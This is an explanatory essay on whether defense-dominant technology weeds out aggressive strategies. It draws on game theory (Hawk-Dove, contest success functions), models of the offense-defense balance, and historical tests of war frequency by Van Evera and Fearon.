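# Defense-dominant technology as selection against aggressive and expansionist strategies

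## What is the argument that easy defense weeds out aggression?

Defense-dominant technology makes it much easier to protect something than to seize or destroy it. Stone walls protected many towns this way before cannon, and strong encryption now protects private messages. This is the basis for a hopeful argument about the long-run future. If conquest is rarely worth the effort, those who live by it should fall behind, and gentler societies should not have to become ruthless to survive.

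The argument is a response to an old worry, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described in a July 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete. Roughly, the worry is that power wins competitions and is different from goodness, so a long enough contest might gradually eliminate leisure, beauty, concern for the weak and perhaps even consciousness. If easy defense makes that contest less intense, that is a further reason to pursue defensive accelerationism, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's program to speed up protective technologies ahead of harmful ones.

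Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Where defense is cheap, an attack costs more than it yields.
2. Those who spend on attacks therefore grow more slowly than those who spend the same resources on building.
3. Over time the attackers come to hold a smaller share of the world's people, wealth or territory, and fewer others imitate them.
4. Everyone else can stop matching them. A society can keep its scruples, its short working week or its small army without losing its land to a harsher neighbor.

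The argument relies mainly on compound growth. Suppose attackers hold resources A and builders hold resources B, and the two grow at steady yearly rates a and b. After t years the ratio A/B has changed by a factor of e^((a−b)t). If attackers grow one percentage point a year more slowly, the ratio drops to about 37 percent of its starting value in a century, and to less than a twenty-thousandth of it in a thousand years. So a small handicap is enough, given time. But attackers can keep growing while their share shrinks, and even a rare attacker may still be large.

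Good defenses could also let peaceful societies ignore attackers without making attackers rare. If a town's walls hold, it is safe however many raiders roam outside. Biologists use the term "relaxed selection" when the pressure against a trait weakens, so that the trait can persist even though nothing favors it. Gentle values could survive behind good defenses in this way even if aggressive strategies did not decline, so evidence that they survive is not by itself evidence that aggression declines.

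### What counts as easy defense, and as aggression

The vocabulary comes from the study of war. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera (1998) defines the offense-defense balance as "the relative ease of aggression and defense against aggression." He suggests measuring it either as the chance that a determined aggressor could subjugate a target with comparable resources, or as the resource advantage an aggressor needs for a given chance of success. Besides weapons, he counts military doctrine, geography, the structure of societies and the alliances a victim can call on as part of the balance.

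Van Evera writes that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so he calls a period "offense dominant" when offense is easier than usual, even if defense still has the edge. Other authors use the phrase to mean that attack is easy relative to defense. If Van Evera is right, defenders have had some advantage through nearly all of history and conquerors have built empires anyway, so a slight advantage can't be enough to weed out aggression. An attacker that needs three times the defender's forces will leave equals alone but may still conquer a neighbor a quarter of its size. In this argument, "defense-dominant" has to mean that an attacker needs *far* more resources than the defender to succeed.

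Van Evera also explains why states should be less aggressive when conquest is hard. Aggressors hold back because they expect heavy losses or failure. Fear, a common motive for expansion, also weakens, because secure states have less need for wider borders, buffer zones or friendly regimes next door. Gains become less cumulative, since a state can't easily use one captured province to capture the next. And because its neighbors also become less aggressive, each state has less reason to expect an attack. But James Fearon, another political scientist, has suggested that easy conquest might make leaders more careful, since losing a war could then mean total defeat. Van Evera grants that the deduction seems sound but finds very few policymakers who reasoned that way. He tests the theory against several historical periods.

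He mostly describes deterrence, though, which differs from selection. A deterred aggressor changes its conduct but keeps its aims. It can build, trade and grow like everyone else, then attack in some later century when the balance shifts. Easy defense penalizes attacking, but it penalizes an aggressor for wanting to attack only to the extent that this drains its resources, for example through failed wars or large standing armies. A patient aggressor loses very little, so the slower growth on which the whole argument rests may never appear.

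Aggression also differs from expansion. An aggressive strategy gains by taking from others, destroying what they have or threatening them. An expansionist strategy prioritizes growth and claiming new resources, and it may never involve attacking anyone. A society that doubles its numbers every generation and settles empty land is expansionist, while a small kingdom that lives off tribute is aggressive. Many conquerors have been both, so the two are easy to confuse, but walls don't slow a rival who is settling empty land.

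### What selection can act on

Selection here means a change in how common different strategies or values are, because some of their carriers survive or grow more than others or attract more imitators. It does not require genes, only that carriers differ, that their differences can be passed on, and that those differences affect growth.

States roughly meet these conditions. They differ in their institutions and military habits, which successor governments inherit and other states copy. Firms pass on routines and designs. Cultures pass on ways of life, and selection among cultures seems to have reshaped the world through the spread of farming. As Guive Assadi recounts in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, farming produced more food from a given area than foraging did, so farmers became numerous and tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Foragers had to migrate, die or take up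 farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, and Assadi thinks most people would probably not have chosen the change if anyone had been able to choose.

The farming case also shows how hard it can be to separate aggression from expansion. The farmers' advantage came from population growth, and the fighting came later. Stronger defenses might have saved some foragers' land, but the farmers would still have eventually outnumbered them.

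Two further candidates, digital minds and lineages of space settlers, lie in the future. Assadi considers digital minds, which could copy themselves easily and be modified to suit their tasks, so selection among them might be very fast. In an extreme case he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they would lose conscious experience if it brought no economic benefit. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson says selection among space settlers would require colonists whose values vary or mutate, colonies autonomous enough to act on those values, and starting points far enough apart for the process to run its course. Under these conditions, he argues, the settlers at the leading edge will be those who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain. Hanson assumes that the first arrival at an unoccupied star owns it and neglects differences in the resources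 needed to defend it. Settlers in his model face intense selection but don't attack each other.

Selection also takes time. Assadi points out that when technology changes quickly, no practice stays advantageous long enough to spread through the whole population, and he thinks choice and mimicry shaped the modern world more than differential growth did. This weakens any version of the argument that relies on fast selection. Over a century of strong defenses, deterrence might change how states behave while barely changing which kinds of state exist. Assadi expects that selective pressure could become strong again if technological change slows or stops. But advanced AI might weaken it by preserving a civilization's values through error correction and resets, which would cut off the supply of new variation.

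### Sagan and Newman's peaceful survivors

Astronomers made an early, related argument. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) recounts the dispute behind it. Michael Hart and Frank Tipler had calculated that probes from a single species, moving well below the speed of light, could cross the galaxy in about 650,000 years. Because that is a small fraction of the galaxy's age and no such probes are here, Hart and Tipler concluded that nobody exists to send them.

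William Newman and Carl Sagan disagreed in *Galactic Civilizations* (1978), which treated settlement as a slow diffusion driven by population growth and found that the nearest civilization would have to last some 30 million years before its frontier reached Earth. In their model, the chance that two civilizations meet rises with the fourth power of their lifetimes, so if all of them lasted a million years, only about one in ten thousand would be in contact with another. If civilizations outgrew warfare within their first hundred thousand years or so, interstellar wars would never happen, because distance would keep aggressive civilizations apart until they had become peaceful.

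In 1983 the same two authors, replying to Tipler, recast the argument as one about selection, in a passage that Hanson quotes at length. They argued that civilizations devoted to territory and violence do not last long after they develop "apocalyptic weapons," while those that avoid destroying themselves are "pre-adapted to live with other groups in mutual respect." They concluded that the only societies old enough to settle much of the galaxy are the ones least inclined to conquer it.

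Sagan and Newman reach a conclusion similar to that of the defense argument, but through nearly the reverse mechanism. In their account, aggressors die because destruction is easy. If every faction on a warlike planet had an excellent shield, the planet might survive its own wars and spread to other stars while still warlike. Strong defense would thus weaken the filter they relied on, and would have to compensate by leaving the survivors with little to gain from conquest.

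Sagan and Newman acknowledge that their filter must also let almost nothing through, since mutual respect has to hold for every state and every individual with very high precision. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues repeat the complaint that this style of explanation assigns one permanent motive to every civilization and every settlement, which some of the same astronomers had earlier named the "monocultural fallacy." A selection argument has a partial answer, because it can start with a mixture of motives and let differences in survival reduce the aggressive ones. But selection may not remove every aggressive lineage, and a single survivor could matter more than a thousand that destroyed themselves if nothing then stops it from spreading.

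Other writers have proposed filters that select against growth itself. The astronomer Michael Papagiannis, whom Hanson also quotes, held in 1984 that only civilizations that replace material growth with non-material goals would survive the limits of their home systems. *Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation* (2013) uses simulations of the Milky Way to explore a related proposal, the "sustainability solution," in which civilizations that colonize rapidly eventually fail. If these proposals are right, they count against expansionist strategies, including peaceful ones, but they don't specifically address whether attacking others is advantageous.

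A recent restatement comes closer to an argument from defense. In *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Borisenko (2026) claims that non-hostile cooperation would spread among civilizations even if it first appeared at random, like a gene, because cooperators can defend one another. He adds that interstellar transport costs too much for conquest or resource extraction to be profitable, and he expects hostile civilizations to survive only as rare anomalies. The claim about transport costs is the defense argument, but the claim about alliances is a separate one because it depends on civilizations trusting each other across light-years. Borisenko also expects cooperators to destroy hostile self-replicating probes, which is hard to reconcile with easy defense because easy defense would also protect an established hostile settlement.

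### Assadi's three ways to escape competition

Assadi is concerned with what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition between actors pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The term does not imply that such a future would be bad. He argues that a world government, strong multilateral coordination, or a strong defensive advantage could prevent it.

Assadi describes the trouble with competition as a collective action problem. A practice benefits whoever adopts it, while part of the harm is spread over everyone, so an actor who abstains alone mostly hurts itself. A world government could forbid the practice if everyone obeyed it, whether they had ceded power to it or been conquered. Strong coordination could achieve the same through an agreement that holds. Assadi's example is the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s drew lots for numbered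 fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and policed the scheme themselves.

A community with a strong enough defensive advantage can give up some growth through restraint without losing its independence, because it can still decide what happens on its own territory whatever its competitors do. The main attraction of relying on defense is that it requires neither obedience nor agreement, so the community doesn't have to persuade its rivals of anything or check whether they are cheating. However, this protects only the territory the community already holds. Rivals who take all the unclaimed resources could still determine what most of the world looks like.

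Assadi offers the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean as a possible precedent. Farmers gradually displaced foragers from arable land on the major continents, but they could not reach the most isolated islands until ocean navigation improved. Distance gave the islanders a strong defensive advantage, and some Andamanese still keep to their old way of life. The example supports the weaker claim that a disadvantaged way of life can persist behind a barrier, but not the stronger claim that easy defense weeds out aggression. The islanders never gained on the farmers, who went on to make up nearly all of humanity, and the barrier lasted only until other people had better ships.

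Assadi then turns his three conditions into a lower bound. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are absent, then:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He declines to fill in the numbers, and sets aside the chance that humanity goes extinct first, which would scale the result down. The formula shows how confident someone must be to dismiss the possibility. Someone who puts each factor at one half gets a bound of 12.5 percent. To get a bound below 1 percent with three equal factors, they would have to think each safeguard about 78 percent likely to appear even after the earlier ones had failed. It also matters that the factors are conditional, because the safeguards interact. Assadi notes that the more technology favors defense, the bigger the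 lead in growth one power would need to overwhelm the rest. Strong defense therefore makes a world government by conquest less likely.

He is unsure whether technology will ultimately favor defense, and the advantage would have to be stable as well as strong. Even then, people might have to forgo consumption now for benefits in the far future, and he doubts that one can count on that. He also leaves aside a problem Lukas Finnveden raised with him, that the same question arises again whenever civilizations from different planets meet.

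The argument could still fail in several ways. Attackers choose weak targets, so they may profit even if the average war would lose money. A people that can't be conquered may still be destroyed or blackmailed, or a single weakness, in its software or its resistance to disease, may undo its other protections. The fastest expanders might take unclaimed resources without a fight, as Carlsmith fears agents with "locust-like" values, who seek only to grow and consume, would do. Strong defenses would also shelter a tyranny from outside pressure, so what they preserve may have little to do with good values.

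## When does cheap defense make attacking a losing strategy?

Attackers fall behind only if attacking slows their growth. In a simple compound-growth calculation, that slowdown is assumed and stays the same every year. In practice, it depends on what an attack gains, what it risks and how many potential victims are prepared, all of which can change as attackers become rarer. Evolutionary game theory studies which behaviors spread when more successful ones leave more copies. In its best-known model of fighting, aggression can be a disadvantage when it is common and an advantage when it is rare.

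### Hawks, doves and retaliators

In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why animals of the same species so often fight by rules that limit injury. In many snake species, males wrestle without biting, and mule deer bucks clash antlers but don't attack a rival's exposed flank. This restraint was puzzling because selection acts mostly on individuals, and an individual that broke the rules should win more mates. The usual explanation, that all-out fighting would damage the species, didn't account for this individual advantage.

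This line of work produced the Hawk-Dove game. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) presents a simple form of it, in which two animals compete for a prize worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or an injury forces it to retreat. A dove only displays, and retreats if its opponent attacks. When two doves meet, each wins half the time, for an average of V/2. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets V and the dove gets nothing. When two hawks meet, one wins V and the other loses C from injury, for an average of (V − C)/2.

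If a share p of the population are hawks, then:

- a hawk averages p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V
- a dove averages (1 − p)V/2

Hawks and doves do equally well when the hawk share p equals V/C, the value of the prize divided by the loss from injury. If the prize is larger than the loss, hawks do better in any mixture and take over. If the loss is larger, the population settles at a hawk share of V/C, so a prize of 10 and a loss of 40 give 25 percent hawks. With those numbers, hawks do worse than doves by 5 points per contest when they make up half the population, but better by 4 points when they make up 5 percent, because they then almost always meet doves. Their handicap therefore shrinks and then reverses as they become rarer, instead of compounding for centuries as supposed.

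More severe injuries therefore reduce aggression in this game without eliminating it. For hawks to fall to 1 percent of the population, the harm from an injury must be a hundred times the value of the prize. Doves do nothing to deter hawks, because they give up the prize whenever they are attacked. Only hawks injure other hawks, so Hawk-Dove models harmful fighting rather than defense.

Maynard Smith and Price's original paper includes a strategy closer to a defender, called "Retaliator," which uses harmless tactics until its opponent turns dangerous and then hits back. They simulated 2,000 contests between each pairing of five strategies. A win earned 60 points, a serious injury lost 100, and each dangerous blow had a 10 percent chance of causing such an injury. In a population of Retaliators, a Retaliator gained an average of 29 points per contest, while a Hawk lost an average of 18. No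 other strategy did better than 29, so a rare newcomer could not spread by outperforming the residents. Biologists call a strategy that resists invasion in this way evolutionarily stable.

However, another strategy, "Mouse", did exactly as well. Mouse never fights dangerously and runs from anyone who does, but Retaliators never attack first, so Mice among them are never tested. Under this relaxed selection, Mice can accumulate by chance. Once they pass about 7 percent of the population, a strategy that occasionally attacks to see whether its opponent will hit back does better than plain retaliation and replaces it. So when peace rests on retaliation, the willingness to retaliate can decay, and a mild form of aggression can then spread.

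Maynard Smith and Price also identified two conditions that favor Hawk. If a single dangerous blow causes serious injury 90 percent of the time, whoever strikes first usually wins, and Hawk becomes stable. Hawk also prevails if retreating unhurt is as bad for an animal as being injured, as it would be for one that fights only one battle in its life. Retaliation therefore restrains aggressors only if defenders usually survive the first blow and contestants who back down can still benefit from having avoided injury.

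Peace can also hold without any advantage in fighting. If injury does more harm than the prize is worth, and every animal fights when it is the owner but retreats when it is the latecomer, nobody gains by behaving differently, because a challenger would face an owner who is sure to fight. Maynard Smith and Parker note that the reverse convention, in which owners always give way, is also stable in theory. But they show that where owners have more to lose, a population that starts out ignoring ownership can evolve to respect it and not to adopt the reverse convention. A modest advantage for defenders might likewise lead a population to respect ownership, even if it is too small to make attack unprofitable by itself. The convention depends on both sides knowing who the owner is, and fights break out when they don't.

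### An illustration with guards and raiders

None of these animals commits resources to defense before an attack, as a town does when it builds walls or a company does when it hires security staff. A hypothetical example shows why this difference matters.

Suppose a farm is worth 10 to whoever holds it. A raid costs 3 to mount and succeeds with probability 0.9 against an unguarded farm and 0.1 against a guarded one. Guarding a farm costs its owner d. There is one potential raider per farm, raiders choose farms at random, and they can't tell in advance which are guarded.

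A raid on an unguarded farm earns 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 on average, and a raid on a guarded one earns 0.1 × 10 − 3 = −2. If a share g of farms is guarded, the average raid earns 6 − 8g, which falls to zero when 75 percent of farms are guarded.

A guard cuts the owner's expected loss from a raid by 8, from 9 to 1. If a share x of potential raiders go raiding, guarding saves 8x on average but requires spending d, so it is worthwhile only when x is above d/8. That threshold is about 6 percent when d is 0.5 and 50 percent when d is 4.

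Both guards stop nine raids in ten, but the expensive one leaves eight times as many raiders as the cheap one. Once raiders become rare, the guard costs owners more than the losses it prevents, so they drop it. When fewer than 75 percent of owners have guards, raiding becomes profitable again and the raiders return. Defense must therefore be cheap as well as effective, or people won't keep it up when the threat is rare. Even a perfect guard at the higher price would leave 44 percent raiding. Guards and raids together cost the average owner 4.5 out of 10 with the expensive guard and about 0.6 with the cheap one.

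The two populations don't have to settle at these shares. Suppose most farms have guards. Raiders lose money and give up, and after years without a raid, owners dismiss their guards. The few remaining raiders then prosper and attract imitators, so owners hire guards again. In the replicator equation, the standard equation for selection, the two shares circle the balance point forever. Someone who observed only a period with few raids might wrongly conclude that defense had won.

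A few changes to the example would stop raiding for good:

- If the guard costs nothing to keep, nobody gains by dropping it, however long the peace lasts. Defenses built into ordinary equipment come closest to this.
- If a raid costs more than 9 to mount, it loses money even against an unguarded farm.
- If a potential raider could earn more than 6 by peaceful work, raiding would never be the better choice. Even a peaceful income of 2 lowers the share of guarded farms needed to discourage raiders from 75 to 50 percent.

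Making the guards visible also stops the raids, but through deterrence rather than selection. An owner without a guard would now be an obvious target and could expect to lose 9, so every owner pays for a guard as long as it costs less than that. Nobody raids, but the potential raiders are still there, so every owner has to keep paying.

The example also treats each farm as having one entrance, whereas real defenses can fail at their weakest point.

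### How much does superior force count?

In the farm example the chances of success are fixed. In most conflicts they depend on how much each side spends, and economists describe this with a contest success function, a formula that turns the two sides' spending into their chances of winning. The economist Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared the main versions. In the most common one, if the sides spend F₁ and F₂, their chances of winning p₁ and p₂ satisfy:

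p₁/p₂ = (F₁/F₂)^m

The exponent m measures decisiveness, or how much an advantage in force raises the chance of winning. Two sides that spend equally have equal chances whatever the value of m, but a side that spends twice as much as the other wins 59 percent of the time when m is 0.5 and 89 percent of the time when m is 3. As m grows without limit, the larger force becomes certain to win. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe a derivation in which m reflects noise, with a higher m meaning that luck has less influence on who wins.

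Decisiveness matters for selection because winning one fight often provides resources for the next. Hirshleifer (2000) concludes in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* that one party is likely to dominate in the long run unless decisiveness is fairly low. In a simplified version, two rivals repeatedly put the same fraction of their resources into fighting, then divide everything according to their success. Each round raises the ratio of their resources to the power m, which measures decisiveness. A lead shrinks toward equality if m is below 1 and grows faster and faster if m is above 1. In the second case, anarchy gives way to domination even though neither side is more aggressive.

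Decisiveness is separate from the offense-defense balance. Garfinkel and Skaperdas model a defender's advantage by giving the defender's forces extra weight in the formula. If that weight makes the defender a b-to-1 favorite at equal spending, the attacker has to spend b^(1/m) times as much as the defender to get an even chance. The table applies this to a defender with a nine-to-one advantage. Its last column instead tracks two rivals through the simplified rounds above, with no defender's advantage.

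| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with twice the rival's spending | Spending an attacker needs for even odds against a nine-to-one edge | What a lead of 1.1 to 1 becomes after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 81 times the defender's | 1.003 to 1 |
| 1 | 67% | 9 times | 1.1 to 1 |
| 2 | 80% | 3 times | 21 to 1 |
| 3 | 89% | 2.1 times | over 10 billion to 1 |

The same defensive edge is nearly insurmountable when decisiveness is low and rather weak when decisiveness is high. So if "defense-dominant" means that an attacker needs far more resources than the defender, it requires both good fortifications and conditions in which numbers count for relatively little. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the edge may also vary with the scale of the conflict.

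Whether a peaceful society can do without arms altogether depends on how success in conflict is modeled. In the ratio formula, a side that spends nothing loses everything to a rival that spends anything at all. Hirshleifer considered this unrealistic and proposed making success depend on the *difference* in spending, which he thought fits better where losers have refuges and victors get tired or distracted. An unarmed society then keeps something even after it submits, because finding and seizing all of its goods takes a lot of effort. In one of his examples, two sides value a prize at 100, and each is content to spend nothing and keep half. In another, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The side that values it more spends about 66 and takes 93 percent, while the other submits without spending anything and keeps 7 percent.

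Mutual disarmament is stable in this version only if decisiveness is low enough relative to the prize. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, a later analysis of the same model, sorts its outcomes into peace, submission, insurgency and war. It identifies better weaponry as an important cause of conflict and, less often, of its resolution.

### Why halfway can be worse than either extreme

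In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe argue that not every step toward defense makes the world better. In their model, two equally rich states repeatedly choose how much to spend on arms and then whether to attack. The winner of a war eliminates the loser, takes its territory and never needs arms again. An attacker with arms A beats a defender with arms D with probability qA/(qA + D), where q measures offensive advantage. At q = 1/3, for example, the attacker needs three times the defender's arms for an even chance of winning.

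They find that the states' combined welfare is U-shaped as q rises. When defense is very strong, a small army is enough to deter attack, so peace is cheap. As offense improves, each state has to spend more of its income on deterrence, until no affordable army is enough and war breaks out. The states are worst off around this middle range, where peace is expensive and wars are large and long. Further improvements in offense raise welfare again, for two reasons.

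One reason is that extra arms are most useful when neither offense nor defense has an edge. If both sides have the same arms, adding 1 percent to the attacker's raises its chance of winning by 0.25 percentage points when offense and defense are evenly matched (q = 1), but by only 0.09 points when either has a ninefold advantage. States spend less on the army when striking first matters more than having the bigger one. The other reason is that wars end sooner when offense has the advantage. The full model treats a war as a series of operations, each of which ends in stalemate with probability 1/(q + 1). The expected number of operations is 11 when defense has a tenfold advantage, 2 when offense and defense are even, and 1.1 when offense has a tenfold advantage.

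A partial shift toward defense can therefore make things worse, but only if it starts from a strong offensive advantage. When the balance is intermediate, a shift in either direction helps, and a strong defensive advantage is still the best outcome. A mild defensive advantage doesn't guarantee peace. In the model, a state may still attack if the gains from winning are large enough, since victory would also free it from paying for arms every year.

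Bressler and colleagues illustrate the middle range with Japan's Warring States period. Castles and loosely organized armies made territory hard to conquer and hold, and the wars went on for more than a century. Professional armies and siege cannon then allowed three successive warlords to unify the country, and the long peace of the Edo period followed. The example fits the model, though they chose it as an illustration rather than a test. What happened between unification and the Edo peace fits less well. After unifying Japan in 1590, Toyotomi Hideyoshi had a huge idle army and had promised his followers new conquests, and in 1592 he invaded Korea. The war killed at least hundreds of thousands of people.

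The model also leaves out factors that matter a great deal in practice. Leaders have often overestimated the strength of offense and so started wars they expected to be short. If war is so destructive that even a certain victory isn't worth having, nobody attacks, whatever the value of q. Bressler and colleagues suggest that nuclear weapons may have put many countries in this position.

For the argument about selection, though, the main limitation is that the model measures welfare, not which strategies survive. Its two states have identical aims, so there is no difference for selection to act on. If their aims did differ, strong offense would be bad for anyone hoping that aggression will die out. Welfare improves on that side of the U because one state destroys the other and then saves on arms, and both states in that range attack, so the survivor is bound to be an attacker. Bressler and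 colleagues acknowledge that consolidation could entrench a bad regime.

### Surviving attackers and outgrowing them

In these models, it is much harder to make aggressive strategies decline, which could be called reversed selection, than to let gentle ones survive, which is relaxed selection.

Relaxed selection requires less of defense, because it doesn't matter whether attackers profit. A gentle society only needs enough left to maintain itself after defending itself and absorbing occasional losses, no matter how many attackers there are. In the farm example, an owner who faces a raid every season loses 1.5 out of 10 with the cheap guard and 5 out of 10 with the expensive one. A community that needs 7 to support itself would survive with the cheap guard but not with the expensive one.

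But the protection must also be compatible with gentleness. If it requires universal conscription, constant secrecy or a readiness to retaliate without mercy, the society survives by giving up some of what it wanted to protect. Mice among Retaliators avoid this only because the Retaliators retaliate for them.

Selection reverses only if attackers do worse than they would have done by building, even when attackers are rare. Hawk-Dove doesn't meet this condition, and neither does the farm example when guards cost money and raiders can't see them. Defenses that are built in or take almost no resources come closest to meeting it, especially if peaceful work is also productive. Low decisiveness helps too, because otherwise one early conqueror could dominate everyone before its slower growth put it at a disadvantage. But none of this hinders an aggressor who lives peacefully until the guards get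 careless.

The number of competitors can also matter. Suppose an attack leaves the attacker 2 units poorer and the victim 5 units poorer. If they are the only two states, the attacker gains relative to its rival despite its own loss. With a hundred states, the 98 bystanders gain relative to both. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (2015) studies small sets of players, such as the countries of a confined region, and finds that selection there favors preferences that reject some peaceful divisions ordinary self-interested players would accept. So when only a few states are left, selection may not work against aggression even if attacks leave the attacker poorer.

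## Has easier defense made conquest rarer among states?

Military technology has changed enough over the centuries to allow a rough historical test of these models. If easier defense discourages conquest, wars of conquest should be rarer in periods when forts, trenches or oceans give defenders an unusual advantage. Political scientists have looked for this pattern since the 1970s and still disagree about whether it exists. Most of their evidence concerns how often states go to war. This bears on selection only indirectly, since war could decline because expansionist states died out or just because they were waiting to attack.

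### The security dilemma

Robert Jervis gave the theory its modern form in a 1978 article, "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma." The dilemma is that a state often can't make itself safer without making its neighbors less safe. If it raises an army only for protection, its neighbors see an army that could invade them. They arm in response, and all of them may end up poorer and in more danger, even though none wanted conquest.

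Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on the offense-defense balance and on whether outsiders can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. A fixed fortress is plainly defensive, while an infantry division could serve either purpose. Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds:

- **Attack is easier, and forces look alike.** This is the most dangerous world. Even a peaceful state has to arm as an aggressor would, and nobody can tell the difference.
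- **Defense is easier, but forces look alike.** The dilemma remains, though in a milder form, because one state can become much safer while making its neighbors only slightly less safe.
- **Attack is easier, but forces look different.** Peaceful states can recognize an aggressor by what it buys and so get some warning. They may still need offensive forces themselves.
- **Defense is easier, and forces look different.** This is the safest world. Peaceful states buy fortifications, and a state that buys siege guns reveals its plans while paying for weapons that don't work very well.

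The last of these worlds suits the selection argument best, because an aggressor there bears an extra cost that peaceful states avoid.

In 1998, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the offense-defense balance more precisely, as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's forces. The ratio applies to a particular pair of states and assumes that both use their forces as well as they can. A country that neglects its defenses therefore becomes easier to conquer even though the balance has not changed.

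Van Evera lists ten ways in which easy conquest leads to war. Some involve greed or fear, and several others involve timing. Suppose a surprise attack turns a 2-to-1 disadvantage in forces into a 2-to-1 advantage. The surprise achieves little if attackers need 3-to-1 odds to conquer, but it decides the war if they need only 1.5-to-1. Easy conquest therefore rewards striking first, and it gives a declining state a reason to fight before its rival gets stronger. When conquest is easy, governments also become more secretive and negotiate less, so more disputes go unsettled.

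Van Evera identifies one effect in the opposite direction, in which confidence in defense can help a conqueror. States rush to help an aggressor's victims when conquest looks easy, because they might be next, but when defense looks strong they expect each victim to manage alone, which lets the aggressor take its victims one at a time. Van Evera thinks this happened in the late 1930s, when Britain, France and the Soviet Union underestimated how effective a German attack could be. He considers this effect weaker than the others combined.

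### Three historical tests

Van Evera's main test covers Europe from the French Revolution to the 1990s. He rated each period using military conditions and diplomacy, including how readily outside powers would help a victim, then compared the ratings with the amount of war among great powers.

| Period | Military conditions favored | Overall balance favored | Leaders believed it favored | Great-power war |
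|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Defense | Neither | Neither | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Attack | Attack | Attack | High |
| 1816–1856 | Defense | Defense | Defense | Low |
| 1856–1871 | Neither | Attack | Attack | Medium |
| 1871–1890 | Defense | Defense | Defense | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defense | Defense | Attack | High |
| 1919–1945 | Attack | Attack | Attack | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defense | Defense | Defense | Low |

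Across Van Evera's eight periods, the amount of war followed leaders' beliefs about whether attack or defense was easier more closely than it followed the actual balance. The actual balance fits worst for the First World War, when machine guns, barbed wire and railways strongly favored defenders but European leaders expected to win quickly by attacking. Military conditions alone fit noticeably less well. They favored defense in five of the eight periods, and the amount of war in those five ranged from low to high. Van Evera made the ratings himself, knowing when the wars had happened, so the close fit is weaker evidence than it looks.

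A leader who wrongly thinks defense is weak won't be deterred, but selection depends on what happens to attackers, whatever they believed. The German and Austro-Hungarian monarchies both gambled on attack in the First World War and neither survived, which fits the selection argument. But Germany was attempting conquest again 21 years after the war ended, under a different regime, so the fall of one aggressive government didn't remove the strategy.

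His second test is ancient China between 722 and 221 BCE. He argues that defenders had the advantage until about 550 BCE, after which mass infantry, conscription and better siege engines strengthened attackers. Wars had once followed a code that forbade killing the wounded or ambushing an army. By the end of the period, armies of hundreds of thousands fought almost constantly and massacred their prisoners. The number of independent states fell from about two hundred in the eighth century BCE to seven in the late fifth century and one in the late third.

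Ancient China is the clearest case of selection among states in Van Evera's article, and there selection favored conquest. The state of Qin (spelled Ch'in in the article) absorbed its last rivals in nine years. But it is hard to say how much the offense-defense balance contributed, because most of the two hundred states had vanished by the late fifth century BC, and some must have disappeared while defense supposedly still had the advantage. Van Evera also uses the falling number of states as a measure of offensive strength, so it can't serve as independent evidence of the effects of that strength. He himself calls the test weak, because historians know too little about the society to rule out other explanations.

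Van Evera's third case is the United States, which should have fought less than others because it had an ocean on either side and no great power nearby. He counts three American wars against other great powers in two centuries, compared with an average of five for Britain, France, Russia and Germany. He considers most of this test weak too, since democracy or a lack of shared borders could explain the difference. The United States also took a large part of a continent from much weaker opponents during the same period, and its natural defenses protected it as effectively as they would have if it had not been expanding.

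### The wars before and after Napoleon

The most direct challenge, Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1997), uses a longer record and objects to counting alliances as part of the balance. If outside powers protect victims, war will be less likely, but that is little evidence of the effect of forts or guns. The theory was appealing because it might explain war by things governments don't choose from year to year, such as technology and geography.

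Fearon proposes treating long wars with few decisive battles as evidence that defense was strong, and short wars that end in a rout as evidence that offense was. By this standard, defense was stronger between 1648 and 1789 than between 1815 and 1913. Improved fortresses made war in the earlier period a long series of sieges, and generals were happy to take one or two towns a year.

Yet the earlier period had much more war. Great powers fought each other 20 times in that period, about once every seven years, and four times in the later period, about once every 25 years. The average war involving at least one great power lasted more than five years and killed about 152,000 of the great powers' soldiers in battle in the earlier period, compared with one year and 39,000 soldiers in the later one.

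Fearon draws on this contrast to suggest that easy conquest makes leaders careful. A king could go to war without risking his throne when defeat meant losing only a border fortress, but after Napoleon, losing one battle could bring an enemy army into the capital.

He illustrates the point with a state whose satisfaction equals the square root of the share of its region that it controls, so losing a province lowers its satisfaction more than gaining one raises it. If war is equally likely to bring total victory or total defeat, the state's expected satisfaction is 0.5, the same as from holding 25 percent of the region for certain. If stalemate is an equally likely third outcome and leaves the state with half the region, expected satisfaction rises to about 0.57, the same as from holding 32 percent for certain. The state would therefore accept a peace offer of 28 percent in the first case but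 fight in the second. With two such states, the range of peaceful divisions that both would accept shrinks from between 25 and 75 percent to between 32 and 68 percent.

Other evidence in the same paper favors the usual theory. Of 67 wars between states since 1815, 59 involved countries that shared a border or had less than 150 miles of water between them. The theory predicts this because distance protects defenders, although neighbors also have more to quarrel about. Fearon also accepts that the long peace among nuclear-armed powers is evidence for the theory.

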